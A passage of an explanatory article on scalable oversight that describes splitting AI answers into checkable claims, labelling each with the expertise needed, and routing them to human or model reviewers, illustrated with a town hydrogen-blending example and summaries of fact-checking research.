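# Splitting AI answers into claims and sending each to a reviewer with the right expertise

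## Why an answer that spans several fields needs several reviewers

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check unaided. Developers use human judgments of a model's answers to train and evaluate the model, and those judgments help only if the person can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a question belongs to one field, a developer can hire someone from that field. But many questions span several fields, and there may be no single person who can check the whole answer. One proposed remedy is to split the answer into claims, each a single statement that can be true or false, and label each claim with the expertise needed to check it. Each claim then goes to a reviewer (a person) or a verifier model (an AI model) with that expertise. The verdicts must then be combined into a judgment on the whole answer.

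Suppose an AI tells a town, "Blending 20% hydrogen into the gas grid will cut heating emissions by 20%, from 100,000 to 80,000 tonnes of CO2 a year. The pipes tolerate the blend, the rules allow it, and burning hydrogen emits no CO2." A pipeline engineer confirms the claim about the pipes, a lawyer the one about the rules, and a chemist the one about burning hydrogen. All three are right, but the answer is still wrong because the blend would not bring the town's heating emissions down to 80,000 tonnes.

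### Checking as the bottleneck

An AI model can produce a literature review or a derivation within moments. According to *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a researcher may have to read the original sources, reproduce a result, consult another expert or run an experiment to find out whether the work is reliable, which takes time even if the work is sound. Better models can help with the checking, but they can also generate more interconnected material to check and lead users to work in fields they do not know.

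*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the same imbalance in terms of costs. The cost of automating a task falls fast as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while the cost of having a person verify the result falls more slowly. At some point, checking a given task is still possible but no longer worth the money. In this model, competitive pressure then pushes companies to deploy the output unchecked. This is a theoretical prediction, but *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) reports a small version of it among people using generative AI in hackathons, which are short, intense programming events. Participants who preferred to review AI output in small pieces stopped doing so when time ran short. Participants also could not reliably judge whether the output was correct in domains they did not fully understand.

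One response to the shortage is to ration expert time. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) presents software that rejects as many invalid solutions as it can before a person sees them, subject to a limit on how many valid ones it rejects. The software helped find errors in published papers, and the papers' authors confirmed them. An expert must still be able to judge whatever gets through, and for an answer like the hydrogen one, that expert may not exist.

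### How well outsiders judge

More time does little to help a person who lacks the background. GPQA, released in 2024, is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote so that a web search would not give the answer away. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts that highly skilled people from outside the relevant field scored 34%, against 25% for guessing, after an average of more than half an hour with unrestricted web access. People who held or were pursuing doctorates in the field scored 65%, or 74% after a correction for mistakes identified in retrospect.

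But the GPQA participants had to find the answers themselves. It might be easier to judge an answer that an AI model has already given. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two studies. The first recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions with two possible answers, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. The participants answered alone, questioned a GPT-3.5 model, then answered again, spending about seven minutes on each question. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. Its direct answer was right on three of each participant's four questions.

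The participants were right 55% of the time on their own, little better than chance. After talking to the model, they were right 71% of the time, still significantly below the 75% that the model scored by itself. Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This gave them no overall advantage, although in an exploratory analysis, it helped on the questions where the model was wrong.

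In the second study, people had more time and better tools. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to work through 48 questions each, in much the same subjects, over several weeks. For every question, the freelancer made a first estimate, read an answer from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. One group also received a list of points to look into, written by GPT-4. That group scored 73% and the group without the list scored 74%, a difference well within chance. Ten other people, who used web search and never saw GPT-4's answers, scored 73% on average. Their results varied a lot, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers.

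The finding on confidence is more worrying than the scores. After their research, participants believed GPT-4's answer more firmly than before, even when it was wrong. This happened even among the later participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. A participant who found support for any of the answer's claims may have counted it as support for the conclusion. A council member checking the hydrogen answer could easily make the same mistake, because they will find support each time they look up the pipes, the rules and the chemistry.

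Both studies used models that are now several generations old and questions with only two possible answers, so the percentages will not carry over to current systems. The deference probably will, because other work finds people relying on similar surface cues. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of chatbot answers treated dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible, and missed factual errors.

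Reviewers with some expertise in roughly the right area only partly solve the problem. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared near-experts and deep experts as judges of AI-written research reports. When an AI judge disagreed with them, the two groups kept their own view at similar rates, but the near-experts adopted the AI's view significantly more often. The deep experts mostly attributed the disagreement to subjective judgment. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) draws on a likely explanation from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who argued in 2009 that expert intuition is trustworthy when the environment has regularities to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. A chemist who has had that practice with combustion still lacks it with gas regulation.

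Specialists also make mistakes. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of datasets with annotated errors, includes some on which AI models sometimes outperformed human experts, most clearly a set of adversarial medical questions. Sending a claim to a reviewer in the right field therefore makes a correct verdict more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

### Dividing oversight into small tasks

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, a training method that builds a large judgment out of smaller ones. A person who faces a question too large to answer alone breaks it into subquestions, gives each to a copy of an AI model, and uses the results to decide on an answer. The model then learns to imitate what the person and the copies produced together, which makes it a slightly better assistant for the next round.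 To compare two designs for a city's transit system, for example, copies of the model could separately assess usefulness, cost and risk, and the person would weigh the results. The experiments tested only five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a hand-coded program standing in for the person. The model learned the puzzles almost as quickly as it did when trained on correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments did not show whether people can break up interesting real problems.

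The research organisation Ought studied how people can divide up a question, under the name factored cognition. *Factored Cognition* starts from a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes and, in the full version, 100 assistants of its own. Ought asked how far people can get by combining "small and mostly context-free contributions" from workers who do not know the big picture. This works only for some problems. According to a textbook chapter, *Task Decomposition*, the main requirements are that people can complete the parts independently and that the results combine into a coherent whole.

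Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, put the idea into practice at OpenAI. A fixed procedure cut each book into passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarised the passages, then the summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. Human labellers judged each summary only against the text that had gone into it, so they did not have to read the book. Collecting the same data on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per data point. Over 5% of the best model's book summaries earned six points out of seven. On average, though, its book summaries were much worse than human ones, and they scored lower than its summaries of individual pieces because errors built up from level to level. Some errors came from the splitting itself. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character receives a request for their hand, which the wider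 chapter shows to be an invitation to dance. Given only the passage, the model reported a proposal of marriage. A labeller who saw only the same passage would have had little reason to object. Later work has turned to training a model to do the splitting, and a central question in *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks* is whether sound parts add up to a sound whole.

### Sending the parts to different experts

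The people in these schemes are interchangeable. Ought's assistants are copies of one person, and Wu and colleagues drew on a single pool of trained labellers. Splitting the work among such people saves time and attention but adds no new knowledge. If none of them has studied gas pipes, they can only look things up, as the outsiders in the GPQA test did. Recchia and colleagues also tried a purely automatic version, in which software broke AI answers into separate facts, checked each fact by web search, and had a language model weigh the findings. It did no better than asking a model the question directly.

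Sending each part to somebody who already knows the field changes what the group can find out, but it also creates work that the earlier schemes did not have. Someone or something has to decide what expertise each claim needs, find a person who has it, and decide who gets which claim when good reviewers are scarce. The verdicts also become narrower. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) builds on the fact that a cardiologist can often rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. Combining the results gets harder too. In iterated amplification, one person reads all the subanswers and combines them into an overall answer, but when the parts lie in different fields, there may be nobody who understands all of them well enough to do that.

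*Recursive Oversight Decomposition*, a 2026 proposal, addresses part of this problem for scientific findings that AI systems produce. It assumes that iterated amplification suits tasks with verifiable answers, whereas open-ended scientific claims can fail through hidden assumptions or brittleness. People would oversee how the evidence for a finding is broken into parts, instead of judging the finished finding. Explicit criteria of "scientific completeness" would govern each breakdown, and using several breakdowns would reduce the influence of any one model's bias. The proposal suggests experiments in formal mathematics and biology but reports no results, so it is not yet known whether such criteria would reveal a hidden assumption.

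### The six steps

The full process, from an AI's answer to a judgment on it, has six steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Split | The AI's answer | A list of claims, each understandable without the text around it |
| 2. Label | The claims | An expertise label for each claim: the knowledge or method needed to check it |
| 3. Find reviewers | The labels, and records of what people and verifier models are good at | Candidates for each claim, with an estimate of how well each one fits |
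| 4. Assign | The claims, the candidates and the limits on their time | A reviewer or verifier model for each claim |
| 5. Judge | A claim, with whatever context and evidence comes with it | A verdict on that claim, or a statement that the reviewer cannot tell |
| 6. Combine | The verdicts, and a record of how the claims depend on one another | A judgment on the whole answer |

The first step splits the hydrogen answer into a claim about pipes, a claim about rules, a claim about combustion and the headline claim about emissions. The first three are easy to label. The headline claim is harder because it looks like arithmetic, and a reviewer who checks only the arithmetic will find that 20% off 100,000 is 80,000. Mistakes in one step also carry over to the next. If the split leaves out a claim, no reviewer sees it, however good the matching is.

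No published system appears to run all six steps. The closest is *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which checks the finished work of AI agents. One language model rewrites the agent's work as a graph of claims, with arrows showing which claims rest on which. Other models work out what checks the claims need, run them and audit the results. An ordinary program then computes the verdict by fixed rules, so that no language model can award a pass. Even if the intermediate claims are well supported, the final outcome must also meet its own list of requirements, which a separate model draws up from the task description without seeing the agent's account.

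Sun and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that agents carry out at a computer's command line. On the 36 tasks where some attempts had succeeded and others had failed, the system ranked a successful attempt first 30 times, counting ties. A method that uses the same underlying model to score attempts from their transcripts did so 24 times. This is good evidence that explicit claims and checks can beat a single overall score, at least where software can inspect the result. But the system has no expertise labels or human specialists, and language models fill every role that calls for judgment.

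Other systems contain the middle steps in a simple form. *ProvenanceTrace* (2026), built for business use, splits answers into claims and sends them through different automatic checks. It compares plain-text claims with the source evidence, and claims that contain a number must also pass checks of value, unit and scale. *ProCARE* (2026), a system that automates medical studies, used human specialists in its evaluation. Three clinicians and two statisticians reviewed 36 test cases; all five scored the figures and written reports, but only the statisticians scored the code. The researchers divided this work by hand in advance, which is practical for five reviewers and one kind of study. For an AI model that answers questions on any subject, the labelling and matching would have to be redone for each answer. Nobody has yet measured how well the six steps work in sequence, so the evidence has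 to come from research on each step separately.

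## How an answer is split into claims

Most methods for splitting an answer come from automated fact-checking, where software reads the claims. FActScore (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for later methods. A language model breaks a biography into "atomic facts", or single pieces of information, and another model compares each fact with Wikipedia. The biography's score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. SAFE (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) keeps this design but checks each claim through Google searches. It also has a separate prompt for decontextualisation, which means rewriting a claim so that a reader can understand it on its own, in the simplest case by replacing "she" with the person's name.

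SAFE has no instructions for sentences with nothing to check, and it treats every sentence as having one clear meaning. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a method that addresses both problems and is a good example of careful splitting.

### The steps of Claimify

Claimify takes a question and its answer as input. Ordinary software first divides the answer into sentences and attaches some context to each one, such as the sentences just before and after it. A language model then carries out the remaining steps, one sentence at a time.

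The model first selects the checkable content. It keeps each sentence, drops it, or rewrites it to leave only the checkable part. This step removes opinions and general advice.

Next, the model looks for ambiguity. A word may refer to several things, as "they" and "next year" often do, or the grammar may allow two readings. For example, if a sentence says that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at two companies, each company may have done both or only one. The model may use the question and the context to choose a reading, but a group of readers would probably have to agree on it. If they would not, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. It discarded between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences for this reason, depending on the language model.

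Discarding a few vague sentences is sensible when the goal is an accurate factuality score. In oversight, reviewers could miss an error this way, since it may be in one of the discarded sentences. It would be safer to prompt the model that wrote the answer to clarify them.

In the last stage, the model extracts the claims and rewrites each one to stand alone. It puts square brackets around words it inferred from the context, so that a reader can tell them from words in the original sentence.

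### The hydrogen answer as five claims

The hydrogen answer has two sentences, and both contain something to check. The second sentence uses "the blend" and "it", whose meanings are clear from the first. The first sentence is harder to clarify because "20% hydrogen" could mean 20% of the gas by volume or 20% of its energy, and a cubic metre of hydrogen carries much less energy than a cubic metre of natural gas. Gas engineers normally mean volume. If the town's question specified volume, the splitter can add "by volume" to the claim.

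The splitter may not detect a missing detail if the question did not state it. Metropolitansky and Larson describe the same weakness with dates. Claimify may accept a sentence saying that unemployment fell in California, even though it gives no date, because no phrase in it has two meanings.

Assuming that the question did mention volume, the split looks like this:

| Claim | Words in the answer | What the splitter added |
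|---|---|---|
| 1. The town's gas pipes tolerate a blend of 20% hydrogen by volume. | "The pipes tolerate the blend" | Whose pipes, how much hydrogen, and "by volume" |
| 2. The rules for the town's gas grid permit this blend of 20% hydrogen by volume. | "the rules allow it" | Which rules, and what "it" is |
| 3. Burning hydrogen emits no CO2. | "burning hydrogen emits no CO2" | Nothing |
| 4. Heating in the town emits 100,000 tonnes of CO2 a year. | "from 100,000" | That this is the town's present total |
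| 5. The blend therefore cuts the town's heating emissions by 20%. | "will cut heating emissions by 20%" | "Therefore" |

The figure of 80,000 tonnes doesn't need its own claim, because it follows from the fourth and fifth claims. A splitter that works sentence by sentence could easily drop the "therefore" from the fifth claim, because the answer states its conclusion first and gives the reasons in a separate sentence. The "therefore" makes the fifth claim a linking claim, which states how other claims combine to support a conclusion.

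### Four qualities that conflict

*MaxIM* (2026), a system for training models to summarise text, uses a typical splitting prompt, with instructions to put a single fact in each claim (atomicity), make each claim self-contained (standing alone) and leave nothing out (completeness). The remaining quality people want is faithfulness, which means that if the answer is true, every claim taken from it must be true too.

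A faithful splitter must also preserve the answer's mistakes. The system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) copies claims word for word, because a language model that paraphrases may correct an error before anyone checks it. But a copied claim such as "the rules allow it" is no use to a lawyer who has not seen the rest of the answer. Adding the missing context would help the lawyer, but the splitter could change the claim's meaning while rewriting it.

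Atomicity is hard to define. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of the claim that California and New York banned plastic bags. It can be split into one claim about each state, but also further, into claims such as "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists". They found no clear place to stop, and they left atomicity out of their evaluation.

The sharpest conflict is between keeping a claim atomic and making it stand alone. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) illustrates this with the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson. Suppose a model writes that she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim gives only her name, a checker may find a page about a different Ann Jansson and mark the claim as true. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents this. But if the claim also includes her date of birth and club, the checker may reject it because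 a page about the right person doesn't mention them.

Gunjal and Durrett call a claim "molecular" if it identifies exactly who and what it is about while adding as little as possible. They make "as little as possible" precise by counting documents. Of the rewritten versions that keep the claim's original meaning, the best is the one that the most documents fully support. For example, if a claim is about a Swedish footballer, adding "Swedish footballer" is better than adding her date of birth because more documents about her will support it.

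*Molecular Facts* tested the effects of giving a claim too much context and too little. In the first test, a model added context to 812 claims from ChatGPT answers, which were then checked against generated articles that supported the original claim but omitted one added detail. After a manual check of the affected cases, the paper concluded that needless additions could mislead the checker for 9.6% of claims with a simple rewriting prompt and 1.7% with SAFE's more cautious one. The second test used 726 claims about people who share a name, and counted a verdict as correct only if it also came from the right person's page. Accuracy was 68.7% for atomic claims without added context, 73.4% with SAFE's rewriting, 74.7% with molecular claims and 76.2% with the simple prompt.

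The simple prompt was the most accurate, but it achieved this by adding a lot to the claims. In a hand check of 25 claims, more than half of its rewrites contained too much, while SAFE left 76% of claims ambiguous. Molecular claims had the right amount of detail 52% of the time, the best of the three. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that even a method designed for this purpose fails on nearly half of hard cases.

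To test whether a claim has enough context, Metropolitansky and Larson write a second version with as much context as possible, look up evidence for both versions, and compare the verdicts. With Google as the search engine, the verdicts disagreed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims. For another 7.9%, both versions passed, but the evidence for the shorter claim did not support the longer one. This could happen if an answer calls somebody named Miller the architect of an immigration policy and the checker finds a Miller who designs buildings. Some of the disagreements may come from noise in the search or the automated verdicts, so these figures don't measure only missing context.

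### How often splitting goes wrong

Metropolitansky and Larson tested completeness on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. A language model listed the separate pieces of information in each sentence, marked which ones were checkable, and looked for them in the extracted claims. Claimify missed about one checkable piece in eight. VeriScore, which is stricter about what counts as checkable, missed 44%, and reviewers would never see any errors in what it missed. A third method, DnD, missed only 8%, but it also turned most of the uncheckable material into claims, which would waste reviewers' time.

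The methods do better on faithfulness. In the same tests, 99% of Claimify's claims followed from the source text, compared with 89% to 99% for the other methods. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure from a manual audit of 410 claims from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, so 99.8% were faithful. Thirteen claims (3.2%) needed outside context, and the auditors found that three claims were missing.

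The results were less encouraging in an earlier study, *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which ran SAFE's splitter on answers to 14 real user prompts and had four annotators examine all 451 extracted facts. Of these, 12.68% were incomplete, meaning that the reader needed more context to interpret them correctly. About half of the incomplete facts had lost a condition. For example, one answer said that gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but SAFE left out the condition when it extracted the claim. Another 38% of the incomplete facts had an ambiguous term, and 6% left out what something was being compared with.

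The annotators also looked for facts that the splitter had missed, focusing on relations between statements, such as one thing causing another or happening before it. On average, the splitter extracted 24.5 facts per answer and missed 1.24 of these relations.

The two studies used different splitters and different standards, but the kind of answer probably explains much of the gap between their results. The 2026 audit used biographies and descriptions of things like mountains and chemical elements, which are mostly lists of facts and lose little meaning when split. Liu and colleagues used questions that people had really asked, and the answers contained more conditions and explanations. The hydrogen answer is more like these, so the 99.8% figure is weak evidence of how well a splitter would handle it.

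Medical advice also often applies only under certain conditions. A dose that is safe for a healthy adult may harm a person with kidney disease. If the splitter includes the dose but leaves out the details about the patient, a doctor may reject advice that was correct, or approve a claim that is true of most people but not of the person who asked.

Liu and colleagues added a repair step in which three language models check for incomplete and missing facts. A fact counts as suspect if any of the three flags it. A model then rewrites the incomplete facts and adds the missing relations. Each of the three models agreed poorly with the human annotators, but together they caught 89% of the incomplete facts and 85% of the missing ones. The full method extracted 19.2% fewer incomplete facts than the best alternative, and the repair step cut missing facts by 37%, though many faults remain.

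Competent splitters may also disagree about how many claims a text contains. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) compared ChatGPT's splits with human ones and found a different number of claims for 66 of 277 sentences. Methods differ much more. The four that Metropolitansky and Larson compared produced between roughly 7,400 and 27,700 claims from the Copilot answers.

### Whether splitting improves the verdict

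Smaller claims seem easier to judge consistently. Bouchard and colleagues had two language models grade the same material and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.78 and 0.84 for claims and between 0.63 and 0.70 for whole sentences. The evidence is mixed on whether more consistent verdicts on claims lead to a better verdict on the whole answer.

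*MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change in GPT-4's accuracy when it checked the parts of a statement separately, but doing so cost two to four times as much. *QuanTemp* (2024) found that splitting helped with claims about numbers, especially when the evidence conflicted, and attributes this to better searches. If a statement is partly right, a separate search for each part is more likely to find the evidence against the wrong part.

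*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2025) examined these inconsistent results and identified ways splitting can do harm, such as producing claims that are too small or have lost their context. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) reproduces some of its scores. On long Copilot answers, FActScore's method produced about 73 claims per answer and VeriScore's produced 28. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on supported and unsupported answers, was 50.2% for FActScore's method and 52.2% for VeriScore's, compared with 50% for guessing.

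Splitting an answer into more claims can make a correct answer more likely to be rejected. Suppose a verifier model passes 95% of true claims, its errors are independent, and an answer passes only if every claim does. A fully correct answer then passes about 66% of the time if it is split into eight claims, and about 2% of the time if it is split into 73.

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what makes the difference. They split 399 rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news into 1,169 claims. Annotators judged each claim and marked the relevant passages in news articles. A language model, given different kinds of help, then judged whether each rumour was true or false. The scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising true and false rumours.

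| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Claims with correct verdicts, and all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Claims with correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Claims with their own evidence but no verdicts | 0.549 |
| Claims with their own evidence and another model run's verdicts | 0.596 |
| Claims with all the evidence repeated and another model run's verdicts | 0.434 |

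Splitting clearly raised the score only when each claim came with both a correct verdict and its own evidence. The smaller gain in the second row could be due to chance. When the verdicts came from a model and the evidence was not sorted by claim, splitting lowered the score sharply, although these scores varied more from run to run. On a second dataset, with neither verdicts nor sorted evidence, splitting lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688. On a third dataset, about COVID-19, it made no significant difference.

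These results partly support using experts, since claims are sent to specialists to get correct verdicts. But a model that had the correct verdict on every claim still reached only 0.627. Much of the difficulty in judging these rumours therefore seems to be in combining the verdicts, at least for the model that Akhter and colleagues used.

### Training the splitter against the verifier

If the right claim size depends on the checker, a developer can train the splitter to suit that checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) did this first in a limited way. It measures a claim's size as the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in it, so a claim with one fact scores 0 and one with four facts scores 2. The verifier models in its tests did not do best on single-fact claims. The researchers trained a small program to decide when a claim needed further splitting,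 and rewarded it according to the verifier's confidence.

Magomere and colleagues trained the splitter itself. Their 8-billion-parameter model first imitated about 13,700 splits by a model 50 times its size. It then practised by reinforcement learning. For each sentence, it produced several possible splits, and training made the splits that scored above the group's average more likely. The score is the sum of three rewards, each between 0 and 1. One is for correct formatting. Another comes from a language model that goes through a checklist for every claim, asking for instance whether the claim keeps all necessary conditions. The third depends on the verifier:

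reward = 1 − (p − t)²

Here t is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The verifier gives each claim a probability of being true, and p is the geometric mean of those probabilities. Suppose a false sentence contains one true statement and one false one. If the splitter leaves the sentence whole and the verifier gives it a probability of 0.8, the reward is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. If the splitter separates the true statement from the false one and the verifier gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, p falls to 0.3 and the reward rises to 0.91.

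Across six test settings, the trained splitter led to an average macro-F1 of 71.75%, compared with 69.17% for the same model with the same prompt and no training, and 65.51% for FActScore's method. The trained splitter produced an average of about 8 claims per input, compared with 23 for FActScore's method. Many of FActScore's claims overlapped or were trivial, such as a claim that a certain date is a date. Trivial claims can inflate factuality scores because they are nearly always true.

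The checklist matters because the verifier's feedback alone does not train the splitter well. When Magomere and colleagues dropped both the checklist and the imitation stage, the splitter made fewer and larger claims. It did well on material like its training data, but on a set of general-knowledge answers it scored 64.94%, below the untrained model's 68.57%. The full method scored 67.23% on that set, also below the untrained model. The earlier program that learned from the verifier's confidence had a more serious problem. It left most texts nearly whole, and on the Copilot answers it recognised 94% of the supported ones but only 8% of the unsupported ones.

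*DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) trains a model to split a claim into questions, answer them from a supplied document and reach a verdict. Four of its seven rewards cover the format, the correctness of the verdict, the number of questions, and how different the questions are from one another. A coverage reward tests whether a judge model can reach the right verdict from the answers alone. A quality reward multiplies scores for whether each question is answerable, asks one thing and receives a correct answer, so a zero on any of these makes the whole quality reward zero.

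The seventh reward measures whether each question is necessary. The researchers first had a language model rate each question's relevance, but nearly every question scored about 0.9. They now remove one answer at a time and check the judge's verdict. A question scores 1 if the verdict is right with its answer and wrong without it, 0.5 if the verdict is right either way, 0 if it is wrong either way, and −1 if removing the answer corrects the verdict. The set gets the score of its lowest-scoring question. For the hydrogen answer's conclusion, a question about whether the pipes tolerate the blend would score 0.5, because the emissions figure is wrong whether or not they do.

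The trained model has 7 billion parameters and averaged 86.3% balanced accuracy on nine familiar kinds of test. Before training, it scored 83.7% when asked directly for a verdict. Eight older splitting methods built on the untrained model scored between 75.2% and 81.9%, so they all did worse than not splitting. On two unfamiliar tests, the trained model scored 69.8%, compared with 68.5% for the untrained model when it reasoned step by step. Removing the necessity reward hardly affected results on the familiar tests but lowered the score on the unfamiliar ones by 4.8 points. Training can evidently make splitting worthwhile, but the gain over the untrained model is a few points, and the model received the relevant document each time.

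*CREDENCE* (2026) sets formal limits on how far an answer may be split, instead of using learned rules. This makes the splitter's behaviour easier to predict, but someone still has to choose limits that suit the checker.

### Splitting for a human specialist

These systems fit the claims to a verifier model, which is a very different kind of checker from a specialist. None of the experiments above measured what size of claim suits a chemist or a lawyer. Akhter and colleagues leave open whether separate verdicts and reasons for each claim help human fact-checkers, such as journalists, find missing evidence or just give them more to think about. There are good reasons to expect specialists to need larger claims with more context.

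Splitting an answer into more claims means more expert time spent reviewing it. On the Copilot answers, the splitter that produced the most claims gave about 70 per answer, and the one that produced the fewest gave about 19. At five minutes per claim, an expert would need nearly six hours to review the longer list and just over an hour and a half for the shorter one. Much of the longer list would be fragments that a specialist could quickly judge together. A pipeline engineer would probably rather assess the town's pipes, valves and meters at once than receive a separate claim about each, particularly if the answer depends on how they work together.

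There is also less reason to keep context short when people check the claims. Gunjal and Durrett want few added details because a document may not mention them. A specialist who sees an incorrect date of birth in a claim about a medal can say that the date is wrong and the medal is right. Missing conditions do more harm, because the specialist must then guess what the answer meant or reply that it depends. But a plain "false" doesn't show which part of a larger claim is wrong, so the reviewer needs room to explain.

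It would also help to show the reviewer the original sentence next to the rewritten claim, with the splitter's additions in brackets, as Claimify does. The lawyer could then see that "by volume" came from the town's question and check whether the rules measure the blend the same way.

The fifth hydrogen claim needs the most context. A reviewer who receives only "the blend therefore cuts the town's heating emissions by 20%" cannot tell what the conclusion is based on. They need to see the other four claims, including the words "by volume", to have a fair chance of noticing that a fifth of the gas may not supply a fifth of the heat.

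## How each claim is labelled with the expertise needed to check it

After an answer is split into claims, a person or a program has to work out what a reviewer must know to judge each one. A field label, such as chemistry or law, is rarely enough to choose a reviewer, because claims in the same field can require different levels of expertise. One claim about gas rules may only require someone to look up a published limit, while another may depend on a clause that no court has interpreted and require a lawyer with long experience.

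A useful expertise label therefore gives the kind of check as well as the field. The check might mean looking something up, calculating, running an experiment or exercising professional judgement. The label should also give the difficulty and flag any claim that needs more than one field. The five hydrogen claims could have these labels:

| Claim | Field | Kind of check | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
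| 1. The pipes tolerate the blend | Pipeline engineering | Professional judgement, based on records of the town's pipes and perhaps tests | High |
| 2. The rules permit the blend | Gas regulation | Looking up, with some interpretation | Medium |
| 3. Burning hydrogen emits no CO2 | Chemistry | Looking up | Low |
| 4. Heating emits 100,000 tonnes a year | Emissions statistics | Looking up | Low |
| 5. The blend therefore cuts emissions by 20% | Gas engineering and emissions accounting | Calculating, from the other claims and the energy in each gas | Medium, but looks low |

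The difficulty rating saves expert time. Anyone with a school textbook can confirm the third claim, so there is no need to pay a chemist to do it.

It can also help to tell reviewers what to look for. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, includes guidance from specialists on what a competent report on each topic should contain. Five AI judges scored 45 reports. With a detailed scoring sheet alone, their scores had an average correlation of 0.64 with those of human experts. Adding the guidance raised this to 0.73, compared with 0.81 between the human experts. But guidance like this takes a specialist's time to write, and for some claims writing it would make the review unnecessary. For example, a specialist who could write the ideal note on the fifth hydrogen claim, "check whether the 20% refers to volume or energy", would already have found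 the error.

### When the topic is not the expertise

Suppose an answer states that a drug cut heart attacks by 30% in a trial of 200 patients. The topic is cardiology, and a cardiologist can judge whether the result fits what doctors know about the drug. But a trial that small may have recorded only a few heart attacks, so a statistician is needed to judge whether the difference could be due to chance.

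Most automatic labelling methods detect topics. The simplest is to give a language model the claim and a fixed list of fields and ask it to pick one. *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* describes using a Llama 3 model this way to sort medical exam questions. The list began with 61 specialities in medicine, nursing and dentistry. The researchers merged those that overlapped and dropped those with too few questions, which left 17. There were no correct labels to compare against, so people checked random samples of the model's choices.

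The researchers wanted to compare models' scores by field, and losing a few rare specialities does little harm to that comparison. It could do a lot of harm in oversight, because a claim from a missing field would go to a specialist in a neighbouring one, and nobody could tell from the label that a better match existed.

Another method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software compares the claim's embedding with that of each field's description and picks the closest. This takes little computation, and adding a field only requires writing a new description. But the drug-trial claim would probably be closest to cardiology, because most of its words are about hearts and medicine.

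### Domain vectors in DOCS

*DOCS* (Zheng, Li and Cheng, 2016) presents a crowdsourcing system, which distributes small tasks among many online workers. The system takes the things that a task names and looks them up in a knowledge base, a structured collection of facts about people, places and other entities. It was designed to avoid a weakness of methods that compare wording, which tend to group a question about the heights of two basketball players with one about the heights of two mountains because the sentences are nearly the same.

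The result is a domain vector, a list of numbers that add up to 1 and give each field's share of the task. One of the paper's examples is the question "Does Michael Jordan win more NBA championships than Kobe Bryant?", with politics, sports and films as the possible fields. The software first finds the three names and lists the Wikipedia pages that each could refer to, with a probability for each page. "Michael Jordan" has a probability of 0.7 of being the basketball player, 0.2 of being a computer scientist and 0.1 of being an actor. "NBA" has a probability of 0.8 of being the basketball league and 0.2 of being the National Bar Association. "Kobe Bryant" has only one candidate page.

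Each page then counts towards the fields it relates to. The basketball player Jordan counts towards both sports and films, because he starred in *Space Jam*. The computer scientist and the bar association count towards none of the three. For every combination of pages, DOCS adds up the counts and converts them to shares:

| "Michael Jordan" | "NBA" | Probability | Sports | Films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
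| Basketball player | Basketball league | 0.56 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Basketball player | Bar association | 0.14 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Computer scientist | Basketball league | 0.16 | 1 | 0 |
| Computer scientist | Bar association | 0.04 | 1 | 0 |
| Actor | Basketball league | 0.08 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
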